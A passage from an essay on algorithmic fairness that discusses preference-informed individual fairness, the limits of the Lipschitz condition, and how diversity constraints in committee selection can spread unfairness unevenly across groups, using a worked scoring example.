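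Economists have an older standard, envy-freeness, under which no one may prefer someone else's outcome to their own. Giving the three candidates their first choices meets this standard, but it can be too strict. If a fourth candidate with much lower grades also wants to interview with X, the university can't give i that interview while giving the fourth candidate none.

Kim and colleagues combine the two standards. In *preference-informed individual fairness*, for every pair of people i and j there must be some alternative p that i could have received, such that

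- D(p, M(j)) ≤ d(i, j), so that p would have satisfied the Lipschitz condition in relation to j; and
- i likes what they actually get, M(i), at least as much as p.

When i gets X and j gets Y, giving Y to both would have satisfied the condition exactly, but i prefers X and so has no complaint. The fourth candidate is far from i under the metric, so the university may give that candidate nothing.

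The new rule can leave people much better off. Suppose ten people are at distance 0 from one another, and each values a different one of ten outcomes at 1 and the others at 0. Under the Lipschitz condition, they all have the same chance of each outcome, so the total value is at most 1. The new rule allows a total of 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of possible outcomes, and it can grow with the number of people if their preferences are more complicated.

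The new rule also lets the college give Iris her Braille paper, even if the metric compares only mathematical ability, because she prefers it to Hugo's printed one. But the rule doesn't require the college to help her, because any arrangement that satisfies the Lipschitz condition also satisfies the new rule, including printed papers for both of them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the list of outcomes is given. If no employer at the fair offers part-time work, a parent who needs it can only choose among unsuitable interviews. They also assume that any departure from individual fairness is fair if it follows people's preferences. Society may reject this in some cases, because equal treatment can matter more than giving people what they want. For example, if schools have taught girls that programming is for boys, a careers fair that follows girls' stated preferences will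 reinforce that idea.

Finally, they assume that the decision maker knows people's preferences, which is a particular problem in advertising. Their rule would let a platform show a qualified parent fewer job advertisements than an equally qualified non-parent if the parent prefers toy advertisements. But platforms usually infer preferences from behaviour, and may do so less accurately for minorities. A platform that profits from selling the space to a toy company also has an incentive to conclude that parents want to see toys.

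### What makes a committee diverse

In Fleisher's Affirmative Action example, a university's task includes promoting diversity as well as selecting students who will succeed. Differences between applicants that would otherwise be irrelevant therefore count in the similarity metric.

This only partly answers the criticism. If the college wants a diverse class because students learn more in one, diversity is a means, and evidence that students don't learn more would remove the reason to protect diversity. The college might instead adopt diversity as an end in itself. Applicants are then protected only at colleges that have adopted that end, because the condition does not require other colleges to adopt it.

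Diversity of this kind is also a property of the whole class, while the Lipschitz condition compares two people at a time. Whether another violinist makes an orchestra more varied depends on who else is in it. The linear program can't capture this directly either, because its loss function adds up a separate loss for each person.

The college can sometimes get a diverse class by changing how it draws lots. Suppose two rural and two urban applicants are all at distance 0 and compete for two places. Drawing two names from all four produces a mixed class two thirds of the time. Drawing one rural and one urban name always produces a mixed class, and each applicant still has a chance of ½. But if there is one rural applicant and three urban ones, guaranteeing a mixed class violates the condition, because the rural applicant has a chance of 1 and each urban applicant has a chance of ⅓.

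Diversity rules can also produce unfairness within the groups they are meant to help. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, use an example with 12 candidates for a committee of four. Each candidate has a letter and a score:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

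The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The highest-scoring committee under these rules is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the two best white candidates and the two best men, but neither of the two best women and neither of the two best Black candidates. C has a higher score than both women on the committee.

Yang and colleagues say some unfairness of this kind is unavoidable under the rules, but the committee can spread it more evenly. Choosing A, C, E and K lowers the total by only one point, to 372, and admits the best man, the best woman, the best white candidate and one of the two best Black candidates. To balance groups in general, they measure how well each group's accepted members compare with its rejected ones. They then choose the selection whose lowest group measure is highest, and break ties by the next lowest.

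They give several reasons for wanting diversity, including legal requirements, benefits to small groups and society, and the need for representative patients in medical studies. These are good reasons to want a varied set of people, but having one doesn't guarantee respect for anyone in it. K is on both committees. If she withdrew, L could replace her on either one, and the committee would still meet every rule about race and sex. Under those rules, the two women are interchangeable, regardless of their lives, goals and commitments.
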